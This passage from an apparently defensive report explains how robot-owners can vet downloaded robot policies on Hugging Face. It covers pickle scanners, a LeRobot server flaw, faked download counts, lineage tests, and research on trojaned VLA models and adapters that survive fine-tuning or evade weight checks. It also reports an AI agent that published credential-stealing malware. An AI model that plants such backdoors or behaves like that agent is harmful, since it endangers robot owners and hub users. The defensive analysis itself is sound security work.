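ModelShield has a perfect score in the first column because the 41 models are the ones it found. The sample of 10,000 is a fairer test, and there it detected five of the eight confirmed cases. Fickling's results depend heavily on packaging, because it reads raw pickle files well but could not open the PyTorch archives in the test set.

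ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious test files. Of those, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, usually just printing a message. Most of the rest needed Windows or missing software, or were broken. A more serious weakness is that malicious code may activate only on a particular input or date, and so do nothing during the test. Reading the file and running it catch different things, and Ali and Case recommend doing both.

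Half of ModelShield's analyses took 12.3 seconds or less, so a hub could run it on new uploads. But Ali and Case limited it to files of up to 5 GB, which excludes π0's 14 GB weight file. They also left out models for JAX, π0.5's original framework. An individual can get some of the same protection by first loading an unfamiliar policy on a computer with no robot attached, no network connection and no stored passwords.

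### The flaw in LeRobot's policy server

LeRobot has had a serious pickle flaw, CVE-2026-25874, in the software that serves policies to robots. The flaw is unrelated to trojans, so owners with clean policies were just as exposed.

The flaw affects a feature that lets the policy run on a separate computer from the robot's. A client program on the robot sends camera images and joint readings to a policy server, which sends back chunks of actions. According to NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, LeRobot versions through 0.5.1 use pickle to unpack data that arrives over an unencrypted connection with no login. Anyone who can reach the server over the network can therefore run code on it, and a malicious server can run code on the robot's computer. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

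The example server in Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* accepts connections only from its own computer, which keeps strangers out. An owner who runs the server on a separate machine with a powerful graphics card loses that protection.

According to The Hacker News, a researcher reported the flaw in December 2025, and LeRobot's developers acknowledged the risk in January. The flaw was still unpatched when details became public in April 2026. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* lists a fix as planned for version 0.6.0.

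Hugging Face announced version 0.6.0 on 7 July 2026, but whether it fixed the flaw is unconfirmed. The announcement does not mention the flaw. OSV's record, updated nine days later, lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version but does not list a fixed version. That cutoff is weak evidence that 0.6.0 is safe, because NIST's entry already contained the words "through 0.5.1" in April, before 0.6.0 came out.

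SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* describes a proposed fix that replaces pickle with safetensors and JSON, a plain-text data format. Owners can check whether their installed `policy_server.py` or `robot_client.py` still calls `pickle.loads` on data from the network. If either does, their copy is vulnerable. The fix as described does not include a login, so the server should stay on a private network even after an update.

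### What a clean scan leaves open

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are in safetensors format | Loading them runs no code, barring a bug in the loader | What the weights make the robot do |
| The hub's scanners report no problem | They recognised no malware or dangerous import | Code they missed, and formats they cannot read |
| The repository has no custom code | The standard loader runs nothing written by the uploader | Plugin packages, outside scripts and flaws in the user's own software |
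| A monitored test run shows no harmful activity | The files did nothing harmful to the computer during that run | Code that waits for another input, date or operating system |

A safetensors file can pass every scan and still contain a trojan, because the scanners check for executable content and the trojan consists of ordinary numbers. No single number is invalid or suspicious, so antivirus software has no signature to match.

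Monitoring the policy's requests to the operating system while it runs doesn't reveal the trojan either. A trojaned policy reads its weights, uses the graphics card and returns an arm command, as a clean policy does. The trigger changes the arm command without changing those requests.

The official π0 weights on Hugging Face have a "Safe" label. A trojaned copy in the same format could get the same label, because the hub's scans do not test how the policy moves a robot. Converting a suspicious pickle checkpoint to safetensors would remove any malicious code but not the trojan, because the trojan is in the weights, which the conversion copies.

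## What downloads, likes and model pages reveal

People often choose a model by its download count, likes, account name and model card. These signals mostly reflect attention, and some are easy to fake. A lack of complaints about a popular robot policy is also weak evidence that it behaves well, because honest users can be happy with a trojaned policy for months if none of them encounters the trigger.

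### How Hugging Face counts downloads

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the download count on a model's page is the number of requests for certain files that stand for the whole repository, by default small ones such as `config.json`. The count includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents. Software often uses these to check whether a saved copy is up to date, so the count can rise when nobody has fetched the weights.

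This rule still seems to apply, as a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) describes it in the same terms. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that repeated downloads by the same user are counted separately. If each start of a policy sends one counted request, a laboratory that restarts its robot twenty times a day adds 600 to the monthly count. By contrast, everything one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

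The count can also be too low. If the loading software never requests a recognised file, the page shows zero however many people use the model, according to a reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*. The Stretch adapter by yashwanthgowdanm shows no download figure. The all-time total sometimes falls, though it should only grow. In June 2026, the total for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4% in five days, and Hugging Face's staff called this a known issue.

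*Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a note by yjernite for one of Hugging Face's research groups, lists further complications, including VPNs, cached copies and the later removal of spam downloads, and recommends that researchers treat the count as a noisy variable. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses the same counts to track the adoption of open models, but errors on individual pages matter less there because the totals cover so many models. For a single unfamiliar robot policy, one person's download habits may explain the difference between 20 downloads and 200.

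A repository can have a high download count without containing a model. In autumn 2026, the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, published through seven accounts, as Antipov reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026). The most popular one posed as a small version of the language model Qwen2. Instead of a model, it contained a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, more than π0's page showed for a whole month. Pluto Security's researchers warned against treating the download count as the number of infected servers.

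### The Open-OSS case

The best-documented case of faked popularity on the hub is a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The AI security company HiddenLayer identified it as malicious on 7 May 2026 and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's document about the model. The card differed in one place, where it told visitors to download the repository and run a script. The script produced fake training output, then fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

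Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated the numbers. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical malicious script two weeks earlier. Hugging Face removed Open-OSS/privacy-filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

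Likes are harder to fake than downloads, because each one needs an account. But getting accounts can't be very hard if somebody used more than 600 of them on a repository that lasted less than a day. Other forms of bulk activity are also common on the hub. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes attackers who used 3,501 Spaces, small web applications hosted on Hugging Face, to promote fake game cheats. Trending rank reflects recent activity, so anyone who fakes that activity can also raise the rank, which means it isn't an independent check.

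The payload here was code, so reading the script or watching it run could have exposed it. Those checks would not expose a trojaned policy promoted the same way.

### What popularity goes with

Genuine downloads and likes are also a poor guide to a model's behaviour. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 Hugging Face models to find which repository features are associated with popularity. They called the top 10% of models popular and the bottom 80% unpopular, first by monthly downloads and then by likes. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups using features such as number of links, model size and number of files.

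The best classifier for telling popular models from unpopular ones reached an AUC of 0.861 for downloads and 0.848 for likes. An AUC of 0.861 means the classifier ranks a random popular model above a random unpopular one 86.1% of the time. Model card length was the most useful feature for both measures, and the number of code examples was also among the top ten. The median card length was 451 words for models popular by downloads and 234 for unpopular ones.

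Of the models that the classifier labelled popular by downloads, 60.8% were popular, and it found only 43.7% of all the popular models. The study does not show that long cards cause popularity, since a company that expects many users may write more. But an uploader controls nearly all of these features and can copy a good card in a minute.

None of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues measured describes how a model behaves. The closest is whether the card's metadata reports any performance results, which made at most a negligible difference to popularity. People choosing a model either do not look for test results or look for them elsewhere.

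Most models have too few likes to support any judgement. Of the 967,002 repositories that Wu and colleagues had before their main analysis, all at least six months old and at least 300 MiB in size, only 66,909 (6.9%) had two or more likes. Within that group, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The two numbers therefore measure partly different things. Automated software accounts for some downloads, while a like usually means that somebody approved of the model, possibly before running it.

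### How much of this applies to robot policies

Wu and colleagues sorted models into six task families, none of them robotics, and put the rest into a mixed group, so they did not examine robot policies separately. When they trained the classifier on some groups and tested it on another, the AUC fell by 0.12 to 0.17 on average, so the exact figures may not carry over to robots. The size limit also excludes many adapters. A rank-32 adapter for OpenVLA has about 98 million parameters, or roughly 200 MB at two bytes each.

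The shortage of likes probably extends to robot policies. Individual pages can't establish how common it is, but they show what a downloader is likely to find. In June 2026, Jake Gonzales had 34 models on the hub, mostly π0.5 and SmolVLA policies for the SO-101 arm, and none of the 30 on the first page of the list showed any likes. In September, execbat's *pi05-robot-finetuned*, a π0.5 fine-tune for a Franka arm, had no likes and an empty model card. Another π0.5 policy, on a page headed *Model Card for pi05*, still has a placeholder name and the card that LeRobot generates by default. A personal account also hosts a copy of the OpenVLA Collaboration's model. Nothing about these uploads is suspicious.

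| Repository | Downloads shown | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | About 244,000 in under 18 hours | Password-stealing code |
| Fake Qwen2 model | 28,412 by 28 October 2026 | Mining software, no model |
| LeRobot's π0 | 26,860 in a month | Base policy |
| LeRobot's π0.5 | 21,342 in a month | Base policy |
| π0.5 policy with a placeholder name | 654 in a month | Fine-tuned policy |
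| Gonzales's most downloaded policy | 98 | Fine-tuned policy |
| Personal copy of OpenVLA | 21 in a month | Copy of a base policy |
| execbat's fine-tune | 18 in a month | Fine-tuned policy |

The two malicious repositories have the highest counts in the table. A downloader who sorted these eight by popularity would start with the malware.

Low download counts are common across the hub. theCUBE Research estimated in summer 2026 that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 total downloads, while Hugging Face's figure that spring was about half. New uploads cannot explain the gap. The hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models between January and August, so even if every new model and half of the older ones had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would be only about 59%. On either estimate, a low count is no reason to suspect a robot policy, but it is also little evidence that the policy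 is safe.

### Accounts and organisations

An attacker can get an old account by registering one and waiting, but new accounts still deserve some caution. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how, on 24 November 2026, an AI agent used a new account to publish a fake Llama model that stole credentials. Five hours later, the account was back under a new name with another malicious model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day. But many honest people who share robot policies also have short histories. Gonzales had no followers and had updated all 30 of the listed models within the previous two weeks, as one would expect of someone who has just started experimenting with a robot arm.

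A longer history can also mislead, because an uploader can change the files after a repository has gained users. In November 2026, a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the hub found two language models from an account called Mir2k with a Windows remote-control program hidden in their files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that an update on 26 November added the instruction that unpacks and runs the program. A day later, the two repositories had 1,946 downloads between them, most of them presumably from before the update. A repository's download count covers every version of its files. Anyone judging a robot policy should therefore check when its weight files last changed, because earlier downloads are not evidence that the current files are safe.

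A verified organisation is harder to fake because verification links its account to a real company or university. An impostor has to take over that account or hope that visitors mistake a similar name for the real one. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes an account called facebook-llama that imitated Meta's official account, meta-llama, and distributed malicious code.

Verification identifies only the publisher, who may not have trained the model. For example, LeRobot publishes π0.5 weights that Physical Intelligence trained. Both are reputable, but the user is relying on Physical Intelligence's training and LeRobot's conversion, and a badge on LeRobot's page verifies only LeRobot's identity.

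### Model cards and derivative models

A model card is easy to copy, as the Open-OSS case showed. Honest people copy cards too. The personal copy of OpenVLA has the original's card text, and so does a copy of LeRobot's *pi05_base* under another account. Visitors who read only the card could not tell these copies from the originals.

The most useful statements on a model card are those a downloader can check, such as the base model, the training data and the success rate on named tasks. A downloader can compare the weights with the declared base and test the claimed success rate. A false claim about either is a good reason to reject the policy, but true claims do not rule out a trojan, because a trojaned policy can be built on the declared base and still reach the claimed success rate.

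The hub also shows how many other models name a given model as their base. In September 2026, execbat's page listed 527 fine-tunes of LeRobot's π0.5. A count that high suggests that many people have loaded and trained the base model, which takes more effort than clicking a like button. But uploaders declare the base model themselves, so someone could inflate the count by publishing small repositories that name the same base.

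Even genuine derivatives provide little evidence against a trojan. The people who made them were training the policy for their own tasks, not looking for triggers. Further training may also leave a trojan in place, as it did when *BadVLA*'s trojaned policies learned new task suites. If a widely used base model contained a trojan, hundreds of its derivatives could contain it too.

A famous base model can also lend its reputation to an unknown derivative. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) found that derivatives account for a substantial share of downloads on Hugging Face, and warns that attackers can use a trusted model's reputation to promote a malicious version. People expect a fine-tune to behave somewhat differently from its base, so a change in behaviour may not alarm them. When a policy's page names π0.5 as its base, the reputation of π0.5's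 developer, Physical Intelligence, is not evidence that the later training was safe.

### One triggered failure among 500 ordinary ones

Suppose that all the engagement is real. An uploader publishes a trojaned policy that works well, and 500 people each run 20 rollouts with it. The trigger appears once in every 10,000 rollouts on average and always makes the task fail. Without the trigger, the policy fails 5% of the time. The expected numbers are then:

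$$\text{rollouts} = 500 \times 20 = 10{,}000$$

$$\text{triggered failures} = 10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$$

$$\text{ordinary failures} = 9{,}999 \times 0.05 \approx 500$$

A typical user who runs 20 rollouts of a trojaned policy with a 5% failure rate sees one failure, as expected. If each user has a 99.8% chance of never encountering the trigger, there is a 37% chance that none of 500 users encounters it.

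Pooling everyone's results would not help much. The number of ordinary failures varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 22, so one extra failure would not be noticeable in the total. For the triggered failures to add up to twice the standard deviation, users would need about 21 million rollouts, and they would also have to know the exact failure rate of a clean copy. Nobody collects these totals, and the hub records requests for `config.json` but not robot failures.

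The calculation assumes that the trigger appears at random, which is often unrealistic. If the trigger is a particular red mug, it may appear in most of one owner's rollouts and in nobody else's. That owner would have far better evidence than the pooled total provides. But with 499 other users reporting no trouble, the owner might well suspect the robot rather than the policy.

The payload also affects whether users notice and report a trojan. An arm that takes a different box instead of the soup is harder to dismiss than one that misses a grasp, and a single video of it could reveal more about the checkpoint than thousands of success reports. But the owner would have to record the rollout, suspect the weights and post about it where other users would look.

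Reputation works better against trojans with common triggers. If the trigger in the example appeared once in every 20 rollouts, the failure rate would rise from 5% to 9.75%, and many users would have reason to complain. Robot car owners would probably soon discover a trojan triggered by the phrase "robot car", which set off the trojaned adapters in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's study. An attacker who wants the policy to spread has a reason to avoid such triggers, so the trojans that last longest on a hub are likely to be those users rarely set off.

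### Finding fake engagement is a different task

The data behind downloads and likes can reveal coordinated fake engagement. HiddenLayer found it in the Open-OSS likes by looking at account names, and the accounts those users followed led to six more malicious repositories. Name patterns alone are imperfect evidence, because real people also choose usernames made of a first name, a surname and some digits. But 657 of the 667 accounts fit two such patterns, and all of them liked the same repository within 18 hours, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

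Hugging Face is better placed than any downloader to distinguish a few machines sending many requests from thousands of users sending one each. Its request logs can include a scrambled user ID or internet address for each request, along with the country, the software used and whether the request was GET or HEAD. Outsiders see only the totals. Organisations on an expensive enough plan can buy logs for their own repositories, but that gives the data to the publisher, who is the party under suspicion.

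It is sensible to avoid a repository that shows signs of fake engagement, whatever its weights contain, but the absence of such signs is much weaker evidence that the repository is safe. Liu and colleagues' trojaned coding adapter worked almost as well as a clean one, so users would have had good reason to recommend it. Similarly, a trojaned robot policy that stacks cups well could get all its likes from real people who correctly judged what they saw, and analyzing those likes would not reveal the trojan.

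### When reputation deserves some weight

Reputation is most useful when it belongs to people who can be held responsible. A robotics laboratory with named members, several years of releases and published papers has a lot to lose if somebody finds a trojan in one of its policies, whereas an anonymous account can disappear and return within hours. If a robot running the laboratory's policy had an accident, its user would also know whom to contact, and other users could quickly learn which files to stop using.

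When other groups run a policy on their own robots and publish the rollouts, they can confirm that it works outside the uploader's demonstration. They also expose it to new rooms, objects, instructions and starting poses, any of which might set off a trojan by accident. Recorded failures from these tests are far more informative than likes, provided that everyone tested the same version of the weights. A group that trains its own policy from the published data and code can confirm that the method works, but testing that copy reveals little about whether the original weights are clean.

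A publisher's good reputation does not rule out a trojan, because the publisher may not know about it. An honest laboratory could train on a few poisoned episodes, like those in the SmolVLA experiments, and publish the resulting policy under its own name with an accurate model card.

Attackers can also take over an established name. Someone who steals the password to a trusted account gets its history and followers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name and recreate a repository at the old address. Software that fetches a model by name alone would then receive the new owner's files. Unit 42 warns that the same can happen with models that their owners have transferred to another account.

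Robot owners are mainly at risk from old instructions. A tutorial or laboratory script written two years ago may name an account that now belongs to somebody else. Pinning the download to one version also guards against this, because the replacement repository will not contain that version and the download will fail. Cryptographic signing can show who published a file and whether anybody has changed it since, but not how the policy behaves.

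## Comparing a full checkpoint with its declared base

When a policy's page names a base model, the downloader can check that claim without trusting the uploader, because the base model's weights are public. Subtracting them from the new checkpoint's weights can expose a false claim about the base, and it shows what later training or editing changed and where in the network. It is much harder to distinguish a trojan's changes from those of honest training.

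### Finding the base model

Hugging Face has a metadata field for the base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA*. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the field filled in for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) also put the share below 30% in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*.

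If the field is empty, the configuration file may still name the model that training started from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) searched both the field and the file and found a candidate for 93.46% of a set of language models. The written description is less likely to help. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a survey of 1.86 million models, found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's.

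None of these studies measured how often a declared base is wrong, but there are known cases. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Reflection-70B, a language model that its makers promoted as a breakthrough fine-tune in 2024. Volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up. An uploader may also make an honest mistake, such as starting from someone else's fine-tune of π0.5 but listing the base as "π0.5". Subtracting π0.5 from the checkpoint then gives both people's changes combined.

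### How lineage tests work

A lineage test compares the weights of two models to decide whether they share an ancestor. It works because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly relative to their size. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples weights from the same positions in two models and calculates the cosine similarity between the two samples. A compressed copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

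The tool combines this score with three other measures to estimate the probability of shared ancestry, and it warns the user when the weights contradict the declared base. In a test on 13 language models with documented parents, it picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. The highest score among 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66, below the tool's reporting threshold of 0.9. A scan reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, which is enough to establish ancestry, but an examiner looking for small edits needs the complete files.

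modelDNA compares each upload with 37 known base models, and those that the paper names are language models. A scan of an OpenVLA fine-tune might therefore find Llama 2, which is a true ancestor but doesn't show whether the policy came from OpenVLA. The examiner would have to compare it with OpenVLA directly.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on the order of the units inside a network's layers. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Networks that start from different random weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tune keeps its base's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the pairs follow the original order. With four units, two unrelated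 models would line up perfectly by chance once in 24 tries. Real layers have thousands of units, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a close match.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its base, a much larger change than fine-tuning on 150 robot demonstrations.

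Someone who deliberately rearranges the units can defeat this test, so the researchers built a second one that matches units by their activity and is much harder to fool. It can also identify which layers two models share. But both tests show only that two models are related, not which came first. Two separate fine-tunes of π0.5 would match both each other and their common base. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) instead checks whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models, which could help if the weights are hard to compare.

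A policy that fails a lineage test against its declared base should not go on a robot until the uploader explains the mismatch. Passing is weak evidence of safety, since the uploader of a trojaned policy can declare its base truthfully.

### Measuring the change in each part

After confirming the base, the examiner can match its weight matrices to the checkpoint's by name and shape, subtract them, and average the changes within each part of the network. If the checkpoint is an exact copy of the base, every difference is zero. If the uploader merged a LoRA adapter into the base, the subtraction recovers the adapter's correction, BA, apart from rounding errors.

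The simplest average is the mean absolute difference. For a part with N weights, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\left|\theta_p^{\text{download}} - \theta_p^{\text{base}}\right|$$

where θₚ is the value of weight number p. Suppose a part has only four weights:

| Weight | Base | Download | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
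| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.04, so the mean absolute difference is 0.04/4, or 0.01. Taking absolute values stops increases and decreases from cancelling out.

A change of 0.01 matters more in a part with small weights than in one with large weights. *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the overall size of the change by the overall size of the original weights, measuring each as the square root of the sum of squares. In the example, that gives 0.032/0.970, or 3.3%.

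Rounding can distort both measures. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so saving an unchanged weight in this format can shift it by up to 0.00006. The examiner should convert both files to the same format before subtracting.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the INFUSE attack, measured how much ordinary fine-tuning changes each component of OpenVLA-OFT. This version of OpenVLA has an action head, which produces continuous commands, and a joint-state projector, which feeds in the robot's joint readings. Fine-tuning on four LIBERO suites and on real robot recordings changed the vision encoder, vision projector and language model 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and joint-state projector.

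### A trojan that survives the owner's training

These nearly unchanged parts matter because a trojan in them can survive a user's fine-tuning. In INFUSE, the attacker publishes a trojaned base model and has no further influence over it, and users then fine-tune it on their own clean data. Zhou and colleagues used *BadVLA*'s formula to measure the attack success rate after this fine-tuning, and ran the BadVLA attack for comparison.

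| Policy and test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The real-arm policies failed most of their attempts even without a trojan. An untrojaned policy completed 29.3% of its attempts on average, and the INFUSE policy completed 28.3% when the trigger was absent. When the task was to put an object in a box, the INFUSE policy succeeded 18% of the time without the trigger, a blue mug, and 2% of the time with it. An owner could easily miss that difference.

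The trojan's location made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues put it in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, its success rate on LIBERO after clean fine-tuning was only 10.8%.

The 31.7% for BadVLA contradicts *BadVLA*'s own retraining tests, where the attack success rate on the new LIBERO suites averaged between 87.5% and 97.7%, depending on which suite was used to implant the trojan.

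BadVLA assumes a victim who uses the attacker's training service, where the attacker controls how the policy learns, while INFUSE assumes one who fine-tunes a public base model that the attacker no longer controls. Zhou and colleagues argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker influencing the user's fine-tuning. If BadVLA's retraining left the image-processing part frozen, for instance, the trojan there would have survived unchanged, whereas a user who trains the whole network may overwrite it. Zhou and colleagues had an interest in showing that their attack outlasts BadVLA, so an independent comparison would be useful.

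Fine-tuning a suspicious download therefore does not dependably clean it. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for trojaned world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions so that a separate controller can choose among them. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data could leave the triggered failure in place, and more aggressive fine-tuning removed it only after badly damaging normal control.

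### A possible test

The INFUSE measurements suggest that a download needs closer inspection if its vision encoder, vision projector or language model has changed far more than usual. Suppose that clean fine-tunes of a policy change its action head about 500 times as much as its vision encoder. A download with a ratio of only 5 would stand out, and the examiner could ask the uploader which parts they trained and why. This test is an inference from the measurements, and nobody appears to have tried it on a collection of clean and trojaned robot policies.

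The examiner should compare the checkpoint with a release from the original developer, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, or with a conversion by a publisher with a reputation to lose. If an attacker publishes a trojaned "improved π0.5" and somebody honestly fine-tunes it, comparing the result with its immediate parent will show only the honest changes, because the trojan is in both files.

### Honest reasons for a large change

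Benign fine-tuning may also change the vision encoder a lot. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) describes a common way to train on few demonstrations, which uses LoRA to restrict how much the language model and the action part change but lets the vision encoder change freely. An examiner who expected the INFUSE pattern would wrongly suspect many of these policies.

Training more of the network can improve performance. In one *DriftingVLA* (2026) experiment, training only a new action part gave a success rate of 94.57%, while training the vision-language part as well gave 98.32%. An uploader who wants a higher score may therefore change the vision-language part in a way that looks suspicious.

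The normal pattern also depends on the policy's design. The original OpenVLA has no action head, so its language model must learn to produce new movements. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) compared vectors inside the language model of π0-fast, which also uses action tokens, with those in a version fine-tuned on DROID, a dataset of robot demonstrations. Almost all of the largest differences involved action tokens. An examiner should expect changes in the language model of such a policy.

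Zhang and colleagues compared OpenVLA and π0.5 with the vision-language models they were built from, and found uneven changes even within a single part of a model. In OpenVLA's language model, the first layer and the last eight changed more than the layers between. In π0.5's language model, the attention mechanism changed most in the early and middle layers, but hardly at all in the first layer. These changes come from turning a vision-language model into a robot policy, not from a later fine-tune, so they don't show how much a downloaded checkpoint should differ from π0.5. They are still a reason to compare individual layers as well as whole parts.

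### Small changes can matter too

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to plant trojans in vision-language models by editing their weights directly. The agents changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights. In one image-safety model with 4.3 billion weights, the agent changed 13,829. With the trigger present, that model passed at least 98% of the images it would otherwise have flagged.

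An average would not reveal such an edit. Even if all 13,829 of those weights had moved by 1.0, the mean absolute difference across the model would be 0.0000032. The examiner should also count the changed weights and look at the largest changes. A supposed fine-tune identical to its base except for a few thousand weights would be very suspicious, since training normally changes far more. But if the uploader has also fine-tuned the policy, the edits will be mixed in with millions of ordinary changes.

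Resetting suspicious modules does not reliably remove a trojan. Zhou and colleagues tried a defence that audits weight changes and resets some of the network's modules, but resetting 20% of them lowered INFUSE's attack success rate only from 95.3% to 90.4%. The experiment tested removal, so it does not show whether an examiner could tell the trojaned policy from benign ones.

### Why there is no threshold yet

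To judge whether a change is unusually large, an examiner needs a reference set of honest fine-tunes of the same base, preferably made with similar training methods and amounts of data. The hub lists hundreds of fine-tunes of π0.5, but nobody has established that they are all honest. A laboratory could train its own reference set, though its policies might resemble one another more than policies from different developers do.

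A small set of honest fine-tunes gives only a rough threshold. Suppose an examiner has 20 and flags any download whose vision encoder has changed more than in any of them. An honest download from the same population has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all 20, so the rule would flag about 24 of 500 honest downloads on average. If trojans are rare, most flagged policies will be clean, so a flag should lead to closer testing rather than an accusation.

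### Detectors that read the whole model

Some detectors examine all of a model's weights and estimate whether it contains a trojan. No published work appears to have tested one on VLA models, so the best evidence comes from other networks.

The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. It began in 2019 and paid several teams to build detectors, which independent evaluators tested on hidden sets of clean and trojaned models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference sets are available. Its accuracy drops sharply on large, complex networks, where the trojan's effect on the weights becomes too small to distinguish from normal variation.

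One team trained a classifier on summaries of each model's weights. Its AUC, for which guessing would give 0.5, varied widely with the type of model:

| Models tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.68 |
| Several language tasks | 0.77 |
| Object detection | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 0.98 |

The reinforcement-learning agents most resemble robot policies, since they also choose actions. But the programme's finding about large models is a reason to doubt that a detector would score 0.98 on a policy with billions of weights. Reese and colleagues also report that a detector built for one kind of AI often fails on another. A robot policy combines vision, language and action, so a detector built for only one of these would probably need substantial changes.

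The programme also found that ordinary training can create weaknesses that behave like trojans. A model may learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit. A robot policy with such a weakness could be dangerous even if its uploader did nothing wrong, and a detector might have trouble distinguishing the weakness from a deliberate trojan.

A more recent result is encouraging but narrow. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights of their trojaned models, without the clean originals or the ability to run the models. It flagged every trojaned model and none of the clean ones. The agent found abnormally large weights in a few layers whose neighbours were normal, signals passing through usually inactive channels, and output weights that favoured a particular answer, such as "Safe".

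The experiment covered only seven trojaned models, all made by the same direct-editing method. One was PaliGemma, from the model family underlying π0.5, but its trojan made it write a fixed string of digits and did not involve controlling an arm. Trojans planted through training, as in BadVLA and INFUSE, may spread smaller changes over many more weights and leave none of these marks. The preference for a particular answer would also be harder to find in π0.5's action expert, which does not choose from a list of words.

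## Inspecting a LoRA adapter

A LoRA adapter in its own file is easier to examine than a full checkpoint because its matrices A and B already hold the change to the base model, so the examiner does not need to subtract the base weights. It is harder to tell whether a trojan accounts for some of that change. Several detectors do this almost perfectly in their developers' own tests, most of which used text models, but their accuracy can fall to chance when an adapter differs from the ones used to calibrate them.

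### How one trojan can end up in many adapters

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that few people would run a language model from an unknown account, but many will try an unknown adapter, because it is a small download that may improve a model they already use. Of 1,909 adapters on Hugging Face for one version of Llama 2, 1,836 were LoRA.

Liu and colleagues found that an attacker can create a trojan once and merge it with many of other people's published adapters without further training. The merged adapters keep both the useful skill and the trojan, though not always at full strength. The person who trained the original adapter may therefore be honest and unaware that a trojaned copy exists, and good reviews of the original are not evidence that the copy is safe. The experiments used text models, but text models already control some robots, including the robot car for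 which Xie and Wei-Kocsis made trojaned adapters.

### Turning an adapter into 20 numbers

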